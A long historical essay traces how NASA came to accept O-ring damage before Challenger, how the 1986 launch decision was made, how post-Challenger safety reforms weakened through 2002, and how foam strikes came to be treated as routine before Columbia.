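NASA had to start using the Shuttle at some point. If it had waited for 298 safe test flights, it would never have launched a satellite. Customers who spend years building a satellite need a launch date, and people who prepare vehicles month after month need a stable organization, spare parts and standard procedures. The safety panel accepted this, although it insisted that the Shuttle was not an airline. It wanted NASA to set up a separate operational organization because it doubted that centres used to development work could run a regular service. The flights were also useful. In November 1984, astronauts retrieved two stranded satellites on a mission that NASA had conceived and flown within ten months.

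Some insiders also doubted that the word did much harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that Richard Truly, a former Shuttle astronaut who ran NASA's space flight office after Challenger, told an interviewer he did not think it had "fooled anybody within the program", although he called it a signal to the public "that shouldn't have been sent". The presidential commission suspected that managers had forgotten the Shuttle was still in development. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 supports the commission's view of managers, while Mattingly's remark supports Truly's view of the astronauts. But the label affected even people who did not believe it, because an engineer who thought the Shuttle was experimental still had to work to a schedule that assumed it was operational, with too few spares and too little time between flights. The board later counted the label among the organizational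 causes of the loss of Columbia.

NASA therefore had a stronger case for using the Shuttle than for calling it operational. It could have carried satellites while treating every launch as a test, with small professional crews, a full set of instruments and a rule against launching until engineers had examined the vehicle from the previous flight. It would have had to tell customers that dates might slip and Congress that flights would remain few and expensive. Feynman thought NASA owed the public that honesty, even if the government then withdrew its support. Beggs and his colleagues had good reason to fear losing that support, and customers could switch to Ariane.

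## Challenger, 1977–1986: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

A rubber seal in one of Challenger's solid rocket boosters failed. A NASA engineer had objected to the seal's design more than three years before the Shuttle first flew, and from 1981 workers kept finding burned seals in boosters recovered from the sea.

### How the joint worked

Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, shipped each one from Utah in four segments, which workers stacked at Kennedy Space Center. The three connections they made there in each booster were called field joints. The lower rim of one segment, the tang, fitted into a U-shaped channel, the clevis, on the upper rim of the segment below. Two O-rings, each slightly more than a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint in grooves, and putty shielded them from the burning propellant.

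At ignition, hot gas pushed on the putty, which compressed the air in front of the first, or primary, ring. The air forced the ring across its groove and into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring was supposed to seal in the same way. All this had to happen in a fraction of a second, while the pressure inside the booster climbed towards 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi).

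The same pressure made the steel casing bulge, which bent the tang and clevis apart, an effect engineers called joint rotation. A ring had to spring outwards fast enough to stay in contact with the metal as the gap widened. Thiokol later estimated that the secondary ring would seal if needed in the first 170 milliseconds, would be less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and would have only a slight chance of sealing after that.

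Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly, and cold grease is thicker. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that sealing the joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A primary ring that sealed slowly would let gas past for longer, perhaps until the secondary ring could no longer seal the joint.

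### A backup that might not work, 1977–1983

Thiokol had based the joint on that of the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. The Titan's joint had one O-ring, and tightly fitting insulation kept most of the gas away from it. Thiokol used two rings with only putty in front of them. The second ring looked cautious because it added a backup to a proven design. It also let workers check for leaks by pumping air between the two rings. NASA officials praised this feature when they chose Thiokol in 1973, though they based the choice mainly on cost.

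Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure. In a 1977 test, engineers used water to pressurize a casing to one and a half times the motor's pressure, and the joint opened instead, by as much as 0.052 inches. The main purpose of the test was to see whether the casing would hold, and it did. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the opening would cause significant problems.

In October 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos warning of catastrophic leaks and reporting that the secondary O-ring had come away from the metal in tests. His branch chief signed them in January 1978 and January 1979. The presidential commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

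NASA did have some evidence that the joint was safe. By 1980 Thiokol had fired seven motors on the ground without damaging an O-ring, three of them with joints at 40 to 49°F. It had also fitted larger rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the joint. When a NASA certification committee asked for more full-scale tests, the programme replied that it had done enough. But workers had smoothed out flaws in the putty before the ground firings, which made the tests less severe for the rings than a flight would be.

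In November 1980 NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. According to the document recording that classification, nobody knew whether the backup would work once the motor had reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the backup after that point, and in December they changed the rating to Criticality 1, the category for parts with no backup.

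NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other managers said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. Glynn Lunney, who ran the Shuttle programme, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, did not think they were relying on a single seal. They believed the secondary ring would fail only if the parts were at the extremes of their permitted dimensions. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

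### Burned rings become normal, 1981–1984

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the Shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. It eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, about a fifth of the ring's thickness. Thiokol blamed blow holes, small tunnels in the putty that focused the gas into a jet. Only one ring was damaged, so a local fault in the putty was plausible. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody mentioned it at the top-level flight readiness review for the next mission.

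In February 1984 two primary O-rings came back eroded from a single flight, one from a field joint and one from the joint between motor and nozzle. This time Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed at 3,000 psi, about three times the pressure in flight. Marshall and then headquarters agreed to keep flying and accept some erosion.

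The reasoning was respectable, since the engineers had identified a mechanism, estimated the worst case and tested slightly beyond it. But the original design had allowed for no erosion, and the engineers now treated any erosion below 0.090 inches as something they had predicted. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of an anomaly as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. The calculation also assumed that the ring had already sealed. If gas was still rushing past it, the damage could be much worse.

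Meanwhile, a change meant to make the joint safer was making damage more common. NASA had found that at low test pressures the putty alone could hold back the air and hide a bad seal, so by early 1984 it had raised the test pressure for field joints from 50 to 200 psi. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. Field joints were damaged on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. Engineers at both organizations knew about this side effect and accepted it because the alternative was to launch without knowing whether the rings could seal.

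### Cold weather and a failed seal, 1985

In January 1985 NASA launched a Shuttle after three exceptionally cold nights. The air had warmed to 64°F, but the O-rings were still at about 53°F, the coldest of any flight so far. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and heated one of the secondary rings. Boisjoly found the grease between the rings "black just like coal". He worried more about gas leaking past an unsealed ring, known as blow-by, than about a jet striking a sealed one, because blow-by removed rubber much faster.

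Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and called the condition undesirable but acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later explained that the secondary ring had not eroded and that the engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return soon. Mulloy asked for a full history of the problem and took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. For the top-level review, the analysis was reduced to one chart, which did not mention temperature.

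That spring Arnie Thompson, a colleague of Boisjoly's, squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and moved them slightly apart to imitate joint rotation. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) call the evidence mixed. The ring was too slow in this test even at 75°F, yet motors had sealed in ground tests below 50°F, perhaps because gas pressure pushed the rings into place.

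In June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had eroded too. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or explained before each launch, and then waived it for every flight that followed. He explained that workers had tested this joint at only 100 psi, so the putty had hidden a bad seal. Field joints were already tested at 200 psi. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the presidential commission, later suggested to him that the failure should have cast doubt on the erosion calculations for the field joints as well.

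On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that the company had been mistaken to fly "without fear of failure" while it studied the problem. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he warned, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and a leak would kill the crew. He asked for a team dedicated to the seals. Three weeks later Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every damaged ring. They wanted faster work on a repair but concluded it was safe to keep flying if every joint passed the 200 psi test. The commission thought the briefing's history of the damage was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight.

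Thiokol set up the team but gave it little help. Robert Ebeling, a manager there, opened an October report with the word "HELP!" By December he was telling colleagues on the team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, though he admitted he had not told "the right people". That month Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still testing repairs. Brian Russell told the commission he wrote the initial request "because I was asked to do it". Marshall staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said this was an error.

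### The night of 27 January 1986

NASA called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected a low of about 18 to 22°F overnight and 26°F at launch. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, who told him to involve Lund and to make sure that engineers, not programme managers, made the decision.

At 8:45 p.m. the two organizations began a conference call between Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers had faxed charts on earlier damage and on tests of the rings. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the primary ring slower to seal, so gas would leak past it for longer, and by then the secondary ring might be unable to seal. His main evidence was the blow-by on the January 1985 flight. Somebody pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, with its rings at 75°F. Boisjoly,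 who had inspected the hardware from both flights, replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Lund recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He acknowledged asking, in words to that effect, whether he should wait until April. He also pointed out that O-rings had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests, although not in a real joint, and he thought the existing justification for flying with one effective seal still held. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by keeping to its recommendation.

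Even McDonald saw why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, which was simply the lowest temperature of any previous flight. But he did not understand how NASA could launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature at which he believed the motor was qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours in extreme cold.

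Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk in private, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason was reassured by tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it.

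Lund and three other executives then agreed to recommend the launch. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst previous erosion, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Later that night Reinartz and Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

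Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The commission recorded a joint temperature of 31°F, but the joint that failed was probably colder. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, Thiokol later calculated that it had been 16°F, partly because a metal strut had conducted heat from it towards the liquid hydrogen tank. Gas blew past the O-rings at ignition. About a minute into the flight, a flame emerged from the joint and began to burn into the external tank (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006, *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

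### Who had to prove what

Lund told the presidential commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening it tried to convince Marshall that they were not ready, and failed. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said, adding that he realized only days later that the roles had switched.

The burden of proof mattered so much because nobody had good data. No Shuttle had flown with rings below 53°F, and the coldest ground firing had been at 40°F. Under the rule that NASA's engineers associated with Apollo, this lack of data would have kept Challenger on the ground. But on 27 January the engineers were expected to prove that the seals would fail, so the launch was allowed. They could not have met that demand anyway. Richard Feynman, who also sat on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's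 six field joints had not failed, so a proof that the seals would fail in such cold would have been wrong about most of them.

Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Russell, who thought the call was much like an ordinary flight readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Marshall's managers were used to questioning contractors aggressively and may have thought they were doing so again. But this time the tough questions made it easier to launch, rather than harder as in an ordinary review. Robison and colleagues argue that NASA could have considered the boosters ready only by presuming they would work unless somebody proved otherwise.

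### What the undamaged flights showed

Both sides lacked data at 31°F, but they had more relevant evidence than they used. By January 1986 NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of its 24 flights, and seven of those flights had damage in the field joints. The joint temperatures on those seven were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest flights had the most damaged rings, so a plot of the seven is roughly U-shaped and shows no clear effect of temperature. Cherry explains in *Challenger* that the managers left out the other sixteen flights because they thought a flight without damage gave no information about what caused damage.

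All 16 undamaged flights had taken place at 66°F or above, so gas had damaged field joints on all four flights below 65°F and on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been 1 in 253. The stronger leak test could also explain the pattern, because all four cold flights took place after NASA introduced it. But among the 15 flights with that test, damage occurred on all four cold flights and on only two of the 11 warmer ones. On the same assumption, the chance of that is 1 in 91. Anyone on the call could have done this arithmetic with a complete list of temperatures.

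The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley went further in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. If *p* is the probability that gas damages a given ring and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the model is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

Fitting the logistic model to the 23 flights in Simonoff (1999), with six primary rings per flight, gives an intercept *a* of about 5.085 and a temperature coefficient *b* of about −0.116. The estimated chance of damage to each ring is 14 per cent at 60°F, 26 per cent at 53°F and 82 per cent at 31°F. On this estimate, NASA should have expected damage to about five of Challenger's six primary rings at 31°F.

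A damaged ring can still seal, so Dalal and his colleagues also used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events leading up to it. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, and about 2 per cent at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would have removed most of this risk, although even 2 per cent was twice the figure that working engineers gave Feynman for the entire vehicle. The 13 per cent is uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. It is still much better than no estimate, since Boisjoly lost the argument partly because he had no number to offer.

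### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, blamed the engineers. He argued that none of their 13 charts related damage to temperature across all flights, and that the charts included temperatures for only two launches. He plotted an index of O-ring damage against temperature for every flight, showing that damage rose steeply as temperature fell, and claimed that nobody who saw the plot would have dared to launch.

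In a reply that Boisjoly helped to write, Robison and colleagues argue that Tufte plotted the wrong thing, because the engineers feared blow-by more than erosion. In January 1985 blow-by had left jet-black grease around 80 degrees of arc on one joint and 110 degrees on another. On the October flight that seemed to contradict the engineers, the grease was light grey and covered only 30 to 40 degrees. Robison and colleagues add that the engineers had tried to get all the temperatures on Tufte's chart but did not have them, and that he mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures, which had differed by 11 degrees in January 1985.

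The reply is convincing about the physics and about what the engineers could do in one afternoon, but it is weaker as a defence of the two organizations, which had had a year since the cold launch to assemble the temperatures. Field joints had suffered blow-by on only two flights, so the engineers also had good reason to look at the full record of damage. Tufte was still too confident that a chart would have changed the decision. Managers had accepted burned rings since 1984, and a graph showing that more were likely would have shown them damage they already considered tolerable. They needed an estimate of the chance that the joint would fail.

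### Managers or the organization?

The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, often called the Rogers Commission, concluded that the decision to launch was seriously flawed. Neither Aldrich, nor the launch director, nor the head of space flight at headquarters had known of Thiokol's objections. The commission criticized Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them, and found that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. It also quoted Feynman, who compared the flights with eroded rings to "a kind of Russian roulette" in which each success made NASA more willing to try again.

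Vaughan thinks this puts too much blame on individuals. On her account, people followed NASA's rules, and the warnings looked much less clear before the accident than after it. A flight with an eroded ring often preceded one with little or no damage, the cold of January 1985 seemed unlikely to recur, and minor erosion became so frequent that it looked normal. Each review relied on the analysis from the level below, so senior officials received conclusions without the doubts about them. She calls this structural secrecy, to distinguish it from deliberate concealment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with her and rejected Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette, because a player knows that the next shot may be fatal.

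Normalization explains well why intelligent people kept flying the shuttle between 1981 and 1985, but several facts count against it as a full account. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Ray objected before the first flight, and Boisjoly and Ebeling became more alarmed as the damage accumulated. People broke rules as well as following them. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager, but Aldrich never learned of the one on the O-ring joint, and Challenger flew without any record of a waiver. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, yet NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup.

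Her theory also doesn't fully explain the night before the launch. The accepted argument for flying with damaged rings was that the damage stayed within previous experience. By that standard the engineers were right to oppose the launch, since it would be far colder than at any previous one. Mulloy could cite laboratory tests at 30°F, so he may sincerely have thought that he was still within the limits. But the rules did not require him to keep quiet about the engineers' opposition when he spoke to Aldrich. Early that evening, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised telling Aldrich about a possible delay, and Reinartz decided not to.

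## Safety reforms after Challenger and how they weakened, 1986–2002

The Rogers Commission heard many hours of testimony about Challenger before its members realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the conference call on 27 January, and none sat on the mission management team. The commission titled its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program".

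The safety staff were too few, and most of them worked for the people they were supposed to check. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety overall, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the Shuttle hardware. Safety officials had also helped to keep information from the programme's managers. In 1983 Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson, submitted a change that freed project offices from reporting most flight safety problems to the Shuttle programme manager. He later said the old requirements were not productive for an operational vehicle. Marshall sent the programme's managers none of its monthly problem lists for 1984 and 1985. Its quality director, Wiley Bunn, admitted that his office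 had the data on O-ring damage but had never put them together in a way that showed the trend.

The commission's main organizational remedy was a new safety office at headquarters, independent of the programmes and with enough staff to do the job. Its head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have "direct authority" over safety, reliability and quality work throughout the agency. The commission also asked for a new booster joint, tested over the full range of temperatures, and a flight rate that matched NASA's resources.

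### What NASA built

James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, created the office in July 1986 and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it. NASA said its safety workforce would grow by about 24 per cent in 1987 and 35 per cent in 1988. Marshall and Kennedy moved quality staff out of their engineering organizations, and the safety director at each centre now reported to the centre's director. A new reporting system let workers report a hazard to an independent agent if their managers did not respond. NASA also moved control of the Shuttle programme from Johnson to Washington to make it harder for centres to withhold information about problems.

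Early reviews were favourable. In *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had addressed or was addressing the intent of all 39 of the commission's recommendations. A year later the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel noted that design reviews, test results and launch criteria now needed approval from Rodney's staff. It added that the office's future would depend largely on support from NASA's management.

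But NASA had not given Rodney direct authority over the people who did the checking at the centres. He set safety policy for the agency, while they answered to the centre directors and depended on the programmes for money.

### Who paid the safety staff

GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that the safety offices at NASA's centres had budgets totalling about $124 million in 1990. More than 90 per cent of this came from the projects they were checking or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At Marshall, the headquarters safety office supplied $1.1 million of the $13.4 million budget and earmarked it for specific tasks.

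Safety officials at Johnson told the auditors that the space station project office had given them far too little for safety work and then refused a request for more. They said they kept a "minimal" programme going with money from another source. Johnson's safety director wrote to headquarters in July 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". He considered the arrangement the same as before Challenger. Managers at Goddard Space Flight Center disagreed. They had run into no funding problems and thought projects should pay for safety checks because project managers were responsible for safety.

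GAO recommended that the headquarters safety office control the funding for the people who checked the projects' safety work. NASA refused, mainly because project managers might then leave safety decisions to that office. The worry was reasonable, but the projects would have kept their own safety work, which accounted for most of the $500 million or more that NASA spent on safety.

GAO's 1990 review found no case in which the funding arrangement had weakened a safety programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later made the review sound harsher than it was by quoting it as saying that NASA lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". In that passage, GAO was summarizing the Rogers Commission's view of NASA before 1986. Still, GAO's finding offered limited reassurance, because NASA had only recently enlarged its safety staff and dependence on programme funding would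 matter more when the programmes had to save money.

### The case for cutting

In 1990 a White House committee led by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, warned that NASA was attempting too much for its budget and would probably lose another Shuttle within several years. It recommended budget growth of about 10 per cent a year. Instead, the budget stayed roughly flat, and NASA kept its major programmes and looked for savings. From 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any cost overruns on the space station come out of the human spaceflight budget. The Shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget.

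Most of the savings came from cutting staff, as figures from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board show:

| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
| of whom at Kennedy | 1,373 | 788 | 615 |
| of whom at Marshall | 874 | 401 | 337 |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 20 | 12 |

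NASA lost more than half of its own Shuttle staff in nine years, a larger share than its contractors lost. Daniel Goldin, who became administrator in 1992, dismissed the claim that budget cuts would affect Shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". His view had some support at first, since an outside review in 1994 found that NASA had made the early cuts mainly through greater efficiency.

A team led by Christopher Kraft, a former director of Johnson, made the fullest argument for going further. NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995) described the Shuttle as "a mature and reliable system". Workers replaced about 150 hardware packages on an orbiter between flights, although an average flight had only ten anomalies, most of them trivial. Safety work employed as many as 4,000 people and cost over $350 million a year. Kraft's team believed that this "safety shield"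 made managers afraid to make decisions and might make the Shuttle less safe by weakening individual responsibility. It recommended a smaller safety organization, much less NASA oversight and a single company to run operations.

Kraft's team had a reasonable argument about responsibility, which NASA had also used against GAO in 1990. But the team's claim that the Shuttle was mature rested on too few flights. NASA had made just over 40 safe flights since Challenger. That record was compatible with a risk of up to about 7 per cent per flight, by the calculation applied earlier to the first 24 flights. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied in May 1995 that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

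Some insiders objected too. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was about to abandon its practice of having government and contractor engineers check each other's work. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme at headquarters, opposed Goldin's decision to return control of it to Johnson, because NASA had used that structure before Challenger. He argued his case to Goldin several times, lost, and resigned. NASA returned control to Johnson in February 1996, undoing one of its main post-Challenger reforms after ten years.

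### From oversight to insight

In October 1996 NASA signed the Space Flight Operations Contract with United Space Alliance, a company that Lockheed Martin and Rockwell had formed to run the Shuttle. Until then NASA had managed 86 contracts with 56 firms. United Space Alliance took over 61 per cent of the operations contracts, including much of the inspection work. It had to pass safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees, and it kept 35 per cent of any savings. NASA still owned the vehicles and decided when to launch.

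NASA described the change as a move from "oversight", in which its own staff inspected and approved the work directly, to "insight", in which they mostly reviewed the contractor's data and processes. At Kennedy, NASA removed more than 80 per cent of its mandatory inspection points, the steps at which a government inspector had to check the work. At Marshall, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, government inspection points fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, and contractors' inspections fell from 821,000 to 461,000.

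NASA mostly removed inspections that duplicated other inspections or tests, and outside reviewers were not alarmed at first. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (1996) concluded that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) praised NASA for an open culture in which people could take safety concerns to higher levels, though some staff worried about the coming cuts. But the contract the panel reviewed was less than two months old. The panel also noted that safety staff at United Space Alliance, like those at its predecessor, reported to the managers who ran operations.

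### The warning of 1999

Columbia had two failures during its July 1999 launch. A short circuit in damaged wiring shut down two engine controllers, but backups kept the engines running. In one engine, a pin that technicians had used to plug part of the oxygen injector shot out and ruptured the nozzle. Columbia reached orbit, but inspectors then found damaged wiring in every orbiter, and NASA grounded the fleet. Goldin asked for an independent review without regard to cost, according to *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* (McDonald 2003). McDonald, who ran NASA's Ames Research Center, led the review with a team that included experts from the agency, its contractors and the armed forces.

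NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) found a pattern much like the one that had preceded Challenger. Pins had come out 19 times before without rupturing a nozzle, and engineers treated pinning as a standard repair. The team thought those cases should have raised the estimated chance of an ejection to 1 in 10, but nobody had updated the figure. It called this attitude "success-engendered safety optimism" and told NASA not to accept a risk merely because earlier flights had survived it.

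McDonald's team also found that managers were no longer seeing much of the accumulated risk. Columbia had flown in July with more than 500 waivers, many dating from 1988. Once managers had approved a waiver, nobody presented it again at the flight readiness review, and the programme produced no summary of the critical ones. The move to insight had deprived NASA of information it needed for decisions. Quality inspectors talked readily, but the safety organization contributed little and never briefed the team directly. The Rogers Commission had noted a similar absence of safety staff thirteen years earlier.

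An office can decline like this without anyone deciding to weaken it, even while it keeps its place on the organization chart and still signs the launch certificate. A programme short of money pays for fewer safety staff, and those who remain drop the work that has no immediate deadline. In 1995 Marshall cut its safety support contractors from 150 to 80 and stopped statistical tracking of problems in the main engines, the kind of work that could have drawn attention to the ejected pins. Some of the 19 ejections may have happened before then, so the cut does not fully explain why engineers missed the pattern. But a safety office that no longer tracks problems has less to report at reviews, and managers can easily take the lack of reported problems as a sign that the vehicle is sound and a reason to cut again.

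NASA responded to the warnings in part. It added wiring inspections, and in early 2000 it stopped the staff cuts and announced that the human spaceflight centres would hire several hundred people. The inspection system at Kennedy remained weak, and some parts stamped "ground test only" had flown. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors there recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, or 0.014 per cent. Technicians and inspectors told the Columbia investigators that they did not believe the figure. Kennedy's quality managers encouraged inspectors to help contractors fix faulty work without formally rejecting it, so NASA had no easily accessible record of what had gone wrong.

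### What the reforms achieved

The engineering reforms lasted better than the organizational ones. NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the boosters before it flew again in September 1988. The new joint had a third O-ring, heaters, and a metal lip that limited how far the joint could open under pressure. No booster joint caused another accident. In August 1986 President Reagan took private satellites off the Shuttle, and the armed forces moved their payloads to other rockets. This relieved much of the pressure to fly often, although the space station later created new schedule pressure.

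The Shuttle then completed 87 flights in a row without losing a crew, including the launch and repair of the Hubble Space Telescope and nine missions to the Russian station Mir. A NASA official told Congress in 2001 that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five over the previous decade. The flight record was consistent with an improvement but could not confirm its size. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be about 42 per cent. Even after those flights, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per flight was about 1 in 30. The successes are also weak evidence of the safety office's effectiveness, because a better booster joint would have protected crews whether or not anyone checked it independently.

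### Three keys

In 2002 a task force led by the research organization RAND studied whether private companies should take over more of the Shuttle program. *Shuttle disaster came amid privatization debate* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes the task force's finding that NASA was "straddling two worlds", operations and regulation. The task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety body with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. *Alternate Trajectories* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that every option the task force offered included creating such a body.

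Covault (2002), in *Shuttle shakeup eyed for cost, safety goals*, explained how the new body would work.

NASA, the main contractor and a safety organization separate from NASA would each hold a "key", and a launch could go ahead only if all three approved. One member of the task force said people were still discovering too many safety problems "by chance".

Some members also argued that Challenger would have stayed on the ground if contractors had been given a vote, but Thiokol in effect had one and gave it up under pressure from a major customer. A veto is useful only if its holder can use it without risking its funding, so the third key would have needed funding that neither the Shuttle programme nor its contractor controlled. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations or intervene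 during a flight. NASA was still studying the task force's options when Columbia lifted off in January 2003.

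## Columbia, 2003: the foam strike and the decisions made during the flight

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts on a sixteen-day research mission. At 81.9 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external tank struck the leading edge of the shuttle's left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day and tried to assess the damage. Managers turned down their requests for photographs of the wing. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February.

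### Why foam came off the tank

The tank's liquid oxygen was at −297°F and its liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, ice would have formed on the outside, broken off at launch and damaged the orbiter. Machines sprayed foam over most of the tank, but workers had to spray by hand around awkward fittings, including those for the bipod, a pair of struts that held the front of the orbiter to the tank. They built up the foam over each bipod fitting in thin layers and shaved it into a ramp.

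The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that spraying by hand left hidden gaps in the foam, often between layers, that nobody could detect without cutting it open. It thought launch stresses had probably enlarged such defects until the ramp gave way, but it could not identify the exact cause. For years NASA had blamed foam loss on trapped gas expanding during the climb and blowing pieces off, and workers had made small vent holes to release it. Douglas Osheroff, a Stanford physicist on the board, tested this idea by gluing foam to a brass plate and forcing dyed liquid into it from below. The liquid opened a thin crack to the surface and leaked out without throwing off any foam, which suggested that NASA had probably been treating the wrong problem.

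### How a hazard became a maintenance job

NASA originally required that no debris come off the critical zone of the tank. Designers therefore assumed that nothing substantial would hit the orbiter, and its heat protection had to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds. The piece of foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches and weighed about 1.7 pounds. At roughly 700 feet per second, it carried about 12,700 foot-pounds of energy, about two million times the requirement. It hit so hard partly because it was light, so the air slowed it sharply as soon as it came off and the wing ran into it from behind.

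Debris damaged Columbia on the Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, and workers replaced more than 300 tiles. Orbiters went on to average 143 dents per flight, and foam came off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had budgeted for tile repairs from the start, so foam damage looked like routine repair work. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, then the Shuttle programme manager, cited the handling of foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

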